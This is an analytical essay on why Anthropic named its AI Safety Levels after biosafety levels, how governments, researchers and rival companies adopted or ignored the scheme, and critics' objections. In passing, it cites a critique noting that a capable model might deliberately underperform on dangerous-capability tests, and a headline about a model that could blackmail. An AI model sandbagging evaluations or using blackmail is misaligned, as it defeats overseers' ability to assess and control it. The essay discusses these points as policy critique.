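Comparing the policy with Ovadya and Whittlestone's seven components of biosafety, from 2019, gives a similar result. Anthropic's policy had levels, written procedures, staff training, physical security and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report to the board every quarter. It called for outside reviews of computer security, but no outside body defined the levels, and regular audits of the wider safety measures appeared only in the sketch of ASL-4. Nick Joseph, who leads model training at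 Anthropic, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that he would feel more comfortable with external auditors, but that there were not yet any established ones everyone would trust to do the work.

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's safety levels were inspired by US biosafety levels, but wrongly gave their range as ASL-0 to ASL-3. It also mistakenly described the requirement for approval by Anthropic's own board as a way to ensure "independent oversight". The biosafety name could encourage this second kind of mistake, but one article can't show that it did so here.

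### Why the company wanted levels

The researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, developed the idea of an RSP and advised Anthropic on its policy. They explained their reasons a week after Anthropic's announcement, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). They hoped that an RSP would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that stops development only if tests find a danger that the developer can't handle. An RSP would also force a company to turn general caution into specific commitments and give everyone practice for later regulation.

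The post lists five things a good RSP should cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It doesn't use numbered levels or mention biosafety levels. Anthropic added both, and they were apparently Amodei's idea. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, he said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch and "devising and proposing the ASL system".

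Anthropic's main public argument for the scheme was that it gives a company a commercial incentive to solve safety problems, because the company must solve them before it can sell its next model. In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped competition would become a "race to the top" on safety if other leading companies adopted the same standard. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the policy had put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because a late safeguard could delay a release and its revenue.

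Anthropic's staff also gave political reasons. Joseph said it was "a much easier message" to propose precautions that apply only if tests show a dangerous ability, and he thought this could win more support. Amodei made a similar point to the journalist Ezra Klein in The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024). According to a transcript, he called the policy "an exercise in getting a coalition on board" with something that goes against economic pressure. He expected governments to regulate more confidently once most companies followed such rules, because governments could then see that the rules wouldn't kill the industry.

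In November 2024, Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that it was dangerous to cry wolf, because heavy restrictions on plainly harmless models would antagonise people and Anthropic could lose its "place in the conversation". *RSPs are pauses done right*, written by an Anthropic employee in October 2023, had argued that campaigners for a pause in AI development lacked a coherent policy and that good RSPs offered a concrete one.

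These reasons for tying precautions to test results would apply just as well if Anthropic had called its levels Tier 1 to Tier 4.

### Why the company chose the name

Anthropic said much less about why it had borrowed from biosafety in particular. Its announcement and policy identify the source of the levels and describe how the two systems differ, but they don't explain why biosafety was a better model than, for example, the categories regulators use for medical devices. McCandlish told VentureBeat that there was always some arbitrariness in drawing boundaries and that Anthropic "wanted to roughly reflect different tiers of risk", which explains why the policy has tiers but not why they are named after biosafety levels.

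Amodei gave the fullest explanation, which is essentially an analogy. He told Klein that biosafety levels rate the danger of a virus and so determine "what protocols you have to take to contain it". At the Council on Foreign Relations he described the biosafety system and then said, "And so we said, let's have AI safety levels." On this account, biosafety already had the kind of scheme Anthropic needed, in which more dangerous things get stricter precautions.

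Anthropic also drew comparisons with other industries. In the announcement, it reassured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products and likened it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. At the summit, Amodei used cars to show how AI was different, asking his audience to imagine that each new model of car might suddenly gain a dangerous new power. On Lex Fridman's podcast, his long explanation of all the levels didn't mention biosafety, and he compared the science of controlling AI models to the safety of aeroplanes, cars and drugs. The scheme evidently didn't depend on the biosafety comparison, even for Amodei, who devised it.

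Nobody at Anthropic or ARC Evals appears to have said publicly that they chose the name because policymakers would find it familiar. Policymakers were among the intended readers, though. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of emerging government proposals and ARC Evals' work, and hoped they would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". At the summit, Amodei told governments that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. These statements are about the policy as a whole, not the choice of name.

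A small change of wording is the closest thing to evidence about the name. In September the policy attributed biosafety levels to the US government. In November, Amodei called them the "internationally recognized BSL system" in his summit remarks to an international audience. He may have thought the recognition would help his case, though he didn't say so, and the phrase also fairly describes a vocabulary that laboratories use around the world.

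ARC Evals' post seems to suggest otherwise, since it describes RSPs as a first step for companies "rather than designed for policymakers". But that wording is weak evidence of what anyone intended in September, because METR notes that it edited the paragraph on October 26, 2023, after readers worried that it might seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices* appears to contain the original opening, which called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes. ARC Evals was also writing about RSPs in general and had not proposed the biosafety name.

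James Payor, quoted in the online discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, objected that the phrase "Responsible Scaling Policy" assumes that a company can scale responsibly and has no reason to stop. He thought these assumptions were "seemingly deliberately there to make it harder to coordinate an AI stop". This is an outsider's guess about the policy's title, not evidence about why Anthropic named its safety levels after biosafety levels. The idea that Anthropic chose "AI Safety Level" to win over policymakers is also an inference. It is plausible, since Amodei talked openly about building a coalition, but his own explanation of the name is simpler and fits the same facts.

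## Late 2023 and 2024: governments, researchers and other companies respond

Anthropic had hoped that other developers would adopt its levels and that governments would learn from them. Governments and companies adopted much of the policy, especially the rule that a developer should decide in advance which test results would make it add safeguards or stop. But few of them numbered their levels, and the term "AI Safety Level" spread mainly to researchers.

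### Britain's "responsible capability scaling"

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the company also sent its answers in a letter dated October 5. In its answers, Anthropic summarised ASL-1 to ASL-4 and said they were based on the biosafety levels. British officials therefore had the comparison about three weeks before they published their own paper on the subject.

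Governments, researchers and other companies did not use the biosafety vocabulary. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on October 27, 2023, lists nine kinds of safety practice, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Under this heading, it suggests that developers assess a model's risks, set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. This is close to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in name and content, but the thresholds have no numbers or names, and the paper does not mention AI Safety Levels or compare AI with biosafety.

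Several details also resemble Anthropic's policy. The government suggested "buffer thresholds", set low so that a developer would act before a model became dangerous. Anthropic's sixfold safety margin serves the same purpose. The government also asked for more than Anthropic had promised. It wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also wanted developers to consult outsiders when setting thresholds, tell the authorities when a model reached one, and tell them again before release. The government's examples of risk included fraud, which is much less severe than the catastrophes that Anthropic's levels cover.

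The government borrowed from other safety fields instead. It suggested that developers might accept a risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British workplace safety. It compared published information about models to medicine leaflets and nutrition labels. It described customers' identity checks and access to models as "tiered", but not the models themselves. It discussed biology as a source of danger, in passages on weapons and on asking biosecurity experts to look for hazardous material in training data.

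It is hard to say how much of this came from Anthropic. ARC Evals had developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy without numbered levels or a biosafety comparison, and the paper's wording is closer to its version than to Anthropic's. The government thanked ARC Evals' parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and also showed the paper to the companies before publication. In its reply to the government, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that Britain had advocated responsible capability scaling, so each side was endorsing the other's version.

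Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published policies on the same day as the paper, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK Government's list of replies also includes Inflection. In its press release, the government said several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. It credited the publications to Donelan's request, which is direct evidence that companies were responding to the summit.

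### Congress hears about the levels

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the AI Safety Levels to senators on December 6, 2023, and named biosafety levels as their source (Kaplan 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). He was speaking at one of a series of meetings on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had organised. Like Amodei at the British summit, Kaplan described responsible scaling policies as a prototype for later regulation.

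Kaplan also reported encouraging feedback from senior British officials, who were calling on other developers to propose "RSP-like mechanisms". He cited a Politico article published on September 25, six days after Anthropic's announcement. This is the clearest sign that the policy impressed a government early on. But Kaplan was an interested party, and he reported the officials' interest in the mechanism without claiming that they had praised the levels or their name.

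The senators don't appear to have picked up the term. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) began his list of points of agreement by calling AI "the ultimate dual-use technology" and then turned to competition among open-source developers, but neither point concerned levels.

In April 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators outlined a federal licensing scheme for the most advanced models. Its tiers determined how widely a developer could share a model. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers. This is closer to the "release safety levels" that Ovadya and Whittlestone had proposed in 2019 than to Anthropic's scheme. The senators worried a great deal about biological weapons, but they did not refer to biosafety levels. One of their options for the new oversight body was based on the committee that reviews foreign investment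 in American companies.

By September 2024, at least one expert witness was using a different general term. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that "if-then commitments" were a helpful emerging framework for oversight, and gave the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples (Toner 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). The term describes what those policies had in common, which is that if a model can do a certain thing, the company must take a certain precaution. She didn't mention AI Safety Levels or biosafety, and she used rocket launches as her comparison for companies that let launch dates dictate safety work.

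Toner also argued that without independent audits, lawmakers have to rely on what companies tell them about their own safety. She evidently didn't think the existing policies had solved this problem, regardless of what the companies called their levels.

These are a few of many hearings and letters, so other members of Congress may have used the term. But in these, Anthropic introduced the biosafety comparison and the others discussed the same subject without it.

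### The Seoul commitments

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, made voluntary thresholds an international norm. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. They included the main American developers, Zhipu.ai in China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. The UK Government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

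Each company promised to set "thresholds" at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

The commitments do not mention biosafety or numbered levels, and a company could meet them with a single threshold for each risk. It can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, how people will use the model, or some combination of these, as long as somebody can assess whether a model has crossed them. Both AI Safety Levels and a single test score would qualify.

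At the end of the summit, 27 nations made a similar promise. They agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, including for AI that could help build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Laws and the European Union's code of practice came later.

### Researchers who used the term

Some researchers adopted Anthropic's label. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, used AI Safety Levels as its working classification. The paper proposed that developers aim for quantitative guarantees about what an AI system will do. It described three components: a model of the world the system acts on, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets it.

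In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that AI developers borrow "defence in depth" from computer security, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. As part of this, they asked developers and policymakers to agree on AI Safety Levels or an equivalent.

The words "or an equivalent" suggest that Ee and colleagues needed a shared scale, and that another set of names would have served equally well. Dalrymple and colleagues also seem to have used the levels for practical reasons. Anthropic had published a classification with an abbreviation and a definition for each level, so a researcher could cite it without inventing a new one. Neither use shows that the researchers thought the levels worked as well as biosafety levels do. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined the label to cover only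 safeguards, so anyone who relied on it then had to check which version they meant.

The two papers show that the vocabulary was convenient for people outside the company, which is some evidence that they understood it. Two papers are too few to show how common the practice was.

### What other companies called their levels

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of several risk areas. The second version, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

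Most of the others followed after Seoul. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The table compares eight, and most of the information on their later status comes from two sources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that it treated as current in July 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) lists the frameworks of several smaller developers. That list is weaker evidence of a framework's status, since a company can leave a policy on its website without following it.

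| Company | Labels | Numbered? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels | Yes | Revised in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | No | April 2025 version cited as current in July |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Within some risk areas | September 2025 version cited as current in July |
| G42 | Deployment Mitigation Levels and Security Mitigation Levels | Yes, up to 4 | Listed in February |
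| Meta | Moderate, High and Critical | No | Published in February 2025; later status unconfirmed |
| xAI | No named levels; scores on public benchmarks | No | Listed in February |
| Naver | "Low risk" and "risk identified" | No | Listed in February |
| Magic | Critical Capability Thresholds | No | Listed in February |

None of the other seven companies named its levels after biosafety, and some didn't use a series of increasingly strict levels like the one from BSL-1 to BSL-4. For misuse, Naver releases and monitors a model if it judges the risk to be low, and limits access or holds the model back if it has identified a risk. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, use benchmark scores as thresholds for when they need to do more.

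The framework of G42, an Emirati company, most resembled Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes the relevant passages. If a model reaches G42's threshold for biological threats or offensive cybersecurity, the company must have Deployment Mitigation Level 2 and Security Mitigation Level 2 in place, where Level 4 is the strictest. G42 also promised to define a more advanced threshold once a model had reached an existing one, much as Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

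G42's scheme does not take its name from the biosafety levels, but in one respect its structure is closer to theirs than Anthropic's original was. G42's numbers, like biosafety levels, refer only to safeguards, and it describes dangerous capabilities separately, whereas Anthropic had used "ASL-3" for both.

Company policies overlapped fairly broadly. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which METR examined twelve of them. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve covered accountability to some extent, though METR still concluded that each policy was unique.

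### Similar structure, different scales

Two BSL-3 laboratories use the same published description of what BSL-3 involves, but AI companies never had a common scale of that kind. Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and that outsiders often couldn't compare the thresholds or check whether a model had crossed one.

Their cybersecurity example shows how much two similar-looking labels can differ. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's High level is to be able to automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could be High at OpenAI and below the threshold at Google DeepMind, because OpenAI's test concerns what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's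 concerns how much worse the outcome would be than without generative AI. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in its February 2026 policy, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

Anterola and colleagues proposed converting such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a success:

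expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI help and once for a world with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose criminals attempt a certain type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. A further multiplier reflects how the company releases the model, since an attacker can remove the safeguards from a model anyone can download.

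The cybersecurity estimates this produced depend heavily on the authors' assumptions about attack volumes and success rates. For biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to set a number, so nearly three years after Anthropic borrowed its vocabulary from biosafety, researchers still couldn't put the companies' biological thresholds on a common numerical scale.

### Why the name didn't travel

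No company appears to have explained publicly why it passed over the biosafety name, so the reasons have to be inferred.

Other companies probably avoided the term "AI Safety Level" partly because it belonged to a competitor. It was central to Anthropic's policy, and a rival that adopted it would have signalled to customers and regulators that Anthropic had set the standard. Shared labels would also have made companies easier to compare. A journalist could have asked why one company had put a model at ASL-2 when another had put a similar model at ASL-3. Researchers had no such reason to avoid the term, which fits with some of them using it.

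The single scale was also awkward for AI models. A laboratory room has one set of doors and one ventilation system, so one level suits it. An AI model might be dangerous in biology and harmless in cybersecurity, and different risks need different safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights. In 2023 Anthropic gave each model one overall level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind assessed each risk area separately, which gives more information but doesn't produce a single number for the whole model.

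OpenAI's labels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, are also the usual grades for the severity of software flaws, and most engineers at an AI company would know them. OpenAI may not have had that in mind, but the labels needed no explanation. A company that used the biosafety name would have had to explain the comparison and its limits, as Anthropic did at some length.

Companies could also adopt the structure without relying on Anthropic's version. ARC Evals had published the general idea in plain terms, the British government had issued its own description, and companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds.

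### What drove the spread

The timing suggests that pressure from the summits was the main reason so many companies published. Donelan asked for policies in September 2023 and received them in October. The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish, and most of the known frameworks appeared that year. Of the seven other companies in the table, all but Magic were among the original sixteen signatories. The summits also help explain why companies talk about "thresholds", the word used in the commitments they signed.

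Summit pressure is only a partial explanation, however. Anthropic published its policy before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI published its framework before anyone had signed the Seoul commitments. Summit pressure also does not explain where governments got the idea of thresholds. They may have liked it for the reason ARC Evals had given, that people who disagree about the danger can still accept it. A company could also sign without accepting any restriction on its current products, and neither advantage depends on the name.

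The British paper, the Seoul commitments and Toner's testimony contain no trace of the biosafety wording, even though the British officials had received Anthropic's explanation and the Seoul text came eight months after Anthropic's announcement. If the wording had been important, it should have appeared in what governments and companies wrote. A British official might have mentioned containment laboratories, for instance, or another company might have cited BSL-3 to justify its own levels.

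The name could still have helped earlier. An official who read Anthropic's letter in October 2023 may have grasped the idea more quickly because biosafety levels were familiar, and then written it up in the neutral language that governments prefer. The published documents would look the same whether or not this happened, so early drafts or interviews with the officials who wrote the British paper would be better evidence.

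## 2023 to 2025: the criticism that the name lends unearned credibility

Between 2023 and 2025, critics made three complaints that bear on the name Anthropic borrowed from biosafety levels. Some thought AI models were too different from pathogens for the comparison to be accurate. Some thought safety language led people to trust company policies more than they should. Others feared that voluntary policies would give governments an excuse to put off regulation. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because an inaccurate analogy might mislead nobody, and a voluntary policy might delay regulation whatever terms it used. Few of the critics discussed biosafety levels, and most wrote about safety language in general or about company policies as a whole.

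### Known pathogens and unbuilt models

In the autumn of 2023, an early critic of the comparison argued online that Anthropic's higher tiers had to be speculative because nobody had yet built the models they were meant for. The biosafety levels, by contrast, could include named pathogens at each tier because those pathogens already existed.

This is correct, but Anthropic had made the same point on the second page of its policy, so the criticism doesn't show that the company hid the difference. The critic didn't think the problem was fatal and saw the policy as a step in the right direction, praising Anthropic for promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause and for making one person responsible for compliance.

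Biosafety guidance and Anthropic's framework treat unfamiliar hazards in opposite ways. On the 2009 biosafety chart, a close relative of a BSL-4 microbe stays at BSL-4 until there is enough data to move it down. Anthropic kept a new model at the lower level until tests suggested it had dangerous abilities, with a safety margin for error. Following biosafety more closely would have meant starting each much larger model at a high level and moving it down based on test results. Anthropic never promised to do this, and it would probably have delayed every major release.

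The comparison with biosafety helped to separate a good rule for lowering a model's level from a doubtful one. The same critic thought it sensible to lower the level when defences improve, as with a pathogen once a treatment exists, but questioned Anthropic's decision to let it drop if dangerous information became more widely available. Under that rule, a company whose model leaked such information would benefit if the information also leaked somewhere else. The critic added that availability isn't the only thing that matters, because a search engine might record who looks up dangerous information and tell the police, while an AI company might not.

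A commenter with experience of BSL-3 laboratories replied that the biosafety levels felt like a good metaphor, but objected that the commitments were voluntary. That objection belongs with the complaint about regulation. Although this is only one opinion, the commenter's experience makes it slight evidence against the idea that the comparison was badly chosen.

### No highest level

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, examined Anthropic's first policy as if it were a measuring instrument. Because nobody can observe the risk of catastrophe directly, Anthropic inferred it from test results and from experts' attempts to misuse the model, then reported it as a level. Kasirzadeh asked whether the level reflected the real risk and whether different assessors would arrive at the same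 one. She found six problems, one of which concerned the difference from biosafety.

Biosafety levels stop at four, whereas Anthropic's series had no end, and the levels from ASL-4 up had no firm definitions. Kasirzadeh thought this could turn the standard into a moving target, with difficult safeguards put off to deal with vague future threats. She also thought an endless series implies that safeguards can keep up with models indefinitely. If they can't, the series might create "a false sense of safety".

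Anthropic's policy partly answers both points. The company promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so it couldn't postpone the definition forever without breaking that promise. It also wrote that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, including affirmative evidence of a model's safety that was generally impossible to produce in 2023. People who read the policy shouldn't have concluded that safeguards would automatically keep up, though those who had only heard about a numbered series might have. Kasirzadeh raised this as a possibility and gave no evidence about what readers believed. Her worry about a moving target has held up better, since Anthropic stopped defining future levels in 2026.

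The false sense of safety she describes would come from the open-ended series, not from the biosafety name. A reader who knows that BSL-4 is the strictest biosafety level might make a different mistake and assume ASL-4 is the strictest AI level.

Two of her other objections suggest that Anthropic borrowed too little from biosafety. She pointed out that Anthropic assessed models individually, although an attacker could combine several that are each safe alone. A biosafety assessment covers the procedure as well as the microbe, and an AI assessment that also considered how people use a model might catch more of these cases. She also worried that a developer could put a model at too low a level and release it with too few safeguards. She suggested financial obligations linked to the accuracy of the classification, and oversight panels drawn from varied fields. Many American laboratories already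 have a biosafety committee that reports to NIH and does part of what such a panel would do.

### Whether an analogy can be unhelpful in general

David Manheim argued more broadly against the analogy in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He compared biological risk and AI risk in three respects and found the differences more compelling than the similarities.

Manheim described three differences between the risks from pathogens and from AI. First, pathogens attack bodies, which change little and are well studied, whereas AI could also attack computer systems, courts, politics and infrastructure, few of which were built to withstand it. Second, governments have banned biological weapons and decades of work have made laboratory accidents rarer, whereas ways of managing AI risk were still almost entirely theoretical. Third, laboratories have clear rules for handling pathogens. Manheim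 thought these rules largely effective when people follow them, though he described the requirements to follow them as weak and often ignored. AI developers had no comparable standards and no established body to receive incident reports.

Commenters disputed parts of Manheim's argument. One noted that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood. Manheim answered that immunologists at least agree on methods for finding out whether something works, even if those methods are expensive, whereas AI researchers can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it. His view of laboratory rules is a little generous, because recorded infections have fallen but nobody knows the actual infection rate.

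He also pointed out that laboratory staff generally accept precautions because they protect the staff's own health. An engineer who trains a dangerous model isn't usually the first person it would harm. Anthropic tried to supply a different motive by making the release of its next product depend on finishing the safeguards.

Steven Byrnes objected to Manheim's whole approach. He argued that people use an analogy to make a particular point, and that a difference between the two things matters only if the point depends on it. It therefore makes no sense to weigh all the similarities against all the differences and reach an overall verdict. He said that he and Manheim, for example, are very alike in anatomy and probably quite different in their taste in films, but that the question of whether they are alike in general has no answer.

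Manheim accepted that a careful thinker could separate the good uses from the bad, but said in his experience people often didn't. He did not object to narrow claims, such as that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially. He strongly opposed the general claim that AI needs the same kind of regulation as pathogens.

Byrnes is right about the logic. Manheim's reply is about how people behave, and the only evidence he cited was discussions he had seen. He also didn't mention Anthropic's levels by name, although he noted that comparisons between the two risks had directly inspired policies. Byrnes's test is still the best way to judge the name, because a reader could draw several conclusions from the name, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

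| What a reader might conclude | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous things get stricter precautions | Yes | Yes |
| Experts have already studied the hazards and sorted them | Yes, for known microbes | No, for models beyond those of 2023 |
| The precautions have a record of success | Good evidence for individual controls, but no measured success rate for a whole level | None yet for ASL-3 |
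| Outsiders inspect the work | Some laboratories, depending mainly on the agent | Some outside security reviews |
| Staff protect themselves by following the rules | Usually | Much less directly |

When Amodei explained the name, he was making the point in the first row, which the analogy supports. The name becomes misleading if readers assume the analogy also supports the points in the other rows, as they may do with a familiar term.

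Another commenter defended simple comparisons as the fastest way to get the idea of AI risk across to a complete amateur. Manheim replied that people who speak to the public should give up shortcuts that suggest false things. Byrnes thought this was impossible, since any explanation relies on something the listener already knows. All three were discussing a trade-off that Anthropic also faced, which is that a familiar comparison makes a policy easier to grasp but brings along assumptions that may not fit.

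### Borrowed terms and a "veneer of safety"

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, made the most developed argument that AI companies gain credibility from borrowed vocabulary. They accused the industry of "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI.

In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI developers have taken over the term and loosened it. In their reading, Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already derived from an accepted level of risk. An official who knows the traditional meaning may assume that the developer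 has met that standard and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

Khlaaf and Myers West were also concerned about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They drew on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that AI companies both measure the risk and decide what is tolerable, which is a fair description of Anthropic's policy.

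Khlaaf and Myers West cited that policy but never mentioned biosafety levels. They discussed another numbered scheme, the Safety Integrity Levels that engineers use for protective systems. A system at level 1 may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and each higher level cuts that rate by a factor of ten, to between 0.001% and 0.01% at level 4. Engineers can try to verify that a system meets the rate for its level. Neither biosafety levels nor AI Safety Levels specify a failure rate, so biosafety would have been a poor source for Anthropic to borrow from if it had wanted its numbers to imply measured performance.

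Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that misused terms can mislead officials applies only partly to the biosafety name. "Safety case" is an existing term used with a changed meaning, which an official could easily miss. "AI Safety Level" is a new phrase, and Anthropic said where it came from, so nobody is likely to think that a model at ASL-3 has met the requirements for a BSL-3 laboratory. Defence officials work with safety cases, but few legislators work with biosafety levels, and legislators may know little more than that the higher levels are strict. That could make them easier to mislead, or it could mean that the name has little effect on them. Khlaaf and Myers West did not identify an official who approved a system because of a misused term.

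### Confidence without numbers

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer also wrote that companies sounded safer than they were, but they focused more on the policies' content than on borrowed words. Their review covers policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published it in 2025 as the three writers' own view.

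Collman and colleagues argued that a sound policy would estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. It would also state how much risk the company would accept and stop the work if the estimate exceeded that limit. The five companies instead list the dangers they can foresee and test for those. Tests can miss an ability, and a capable model might deliberately perform badly on them. None of the policies sets out a process for estimating how likely these failures are. Collman and colleagues concluded that the companies were implying an understanding of the risks that they didn't have.

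Collman and colleagues illustrated this criticism by adding words to the companies' sentences. Anthropic had written that "the ASL-2 Standard is appropriate for all of our current models", and they inserted "we believe". The addition makes clear that the statement was a judgement, although the original reads like a finding. They similarly criticised Anthropic for acknowledging the risk from highly persuasive models but leaving it out of its commitments because too little was known about it. They thought that poor understanding was a reason for more caution.

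Collman and colleagues accepted that any number for unknown dangers would be a guess, but thought even a rough guess was useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. Others who were less pessimistic found some of the same gaps. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, and noted that many frameworks don't explicitly connect a model's abilities to harm in the real world. *Responsible Scaling*, in which the AI policy think tank IAPS compared Anthropic's first policy with the British government's guidance, recommended that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

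This is a serious criticism of the policies, but it has little to do with the biosafety name. Collman and colleagues never mentioned biosafety levels, though they discussed what "AI Safety Level" meant and approved of Anthropic's later decision to use it only for safeguards. They held the companies to the standards of the oil industry, nuclear power and NASA, which sometimes publishes its estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure. Biosafety levels would not meet those standards either.

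### Testing the charge of unearned credibility

None of these critics set out the whole argument that the biosafety name gave Anthropic credibility it hadn't earned. It would need to go roughly like this:

1. Policymakers and journalists think that a biosafety level comes with proven precautions and outside inspection.
2. The name "AI Safety Level" leads them to think the same about Anthropic's policy.
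3. Anthropic's policy had no proven precautions for dangerous models and no regular outside inspection.
4. Anthropic therefore received trust that it hadn't earned.

The third step was true in 2023. The first step is plausible, given how films and news reports presented high-security laboratories, but it is a guess about what people believe. The second step is the hardest to establish, and two facts complicate it.

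One defence of the name is that Anthropic described its levels as "modeled loosely" on biosafety and did not claim that they were equivalent. This is a good defence against an accusation of deceit, but it is less useful against the claim that the name misled people, because people can repeat the name without the qualification. Kasirzadeh kept the word "loosely", and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* described the levels as "inspired by" biosafety. But Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, a news article about a later Anthropic model, said without qualification that the levels were "modeled after" the government's. Amodei included "loosely" in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, but left it out when he explained the analogy in an interview, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership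 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

The word "loosely" also leaves unclear which parts are missing. In the passage that introduces the comparison, Anthropic discusses the lack of known examples for its higher levels but not who checks the company's work. A reader who wrongly assumed that somebody outside the company did so would not learn otherwise from that passage.

A biosafety level doesn't guarantee inspection either, so a critic can't accuse Anthropic of borrowing the appearance of a guarantee that every biosafety laboratory has. A senator who assumes that someone inspects every BSL-3 laboratory would be wrong about biosafety even without hearing anything about AI.

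This weakens the charge but does not refute it. Credibility depends on what people believe about biosafety, so a company could benefit from a popular misunderstanding that it did nothing to create. The gap between biosafety's reputation and its reality could even make the name more misleading, because a reader would be mistaken about both systems. But the charge then rests entirely on what audiences believed, and the critics have little evidence about that. Experiments on metaphors make a small effect on beliefs plausible. VentureBeat's mistaken reference to "independent oversight" is one example of such a mistake, but nothing shows that the name caused it.

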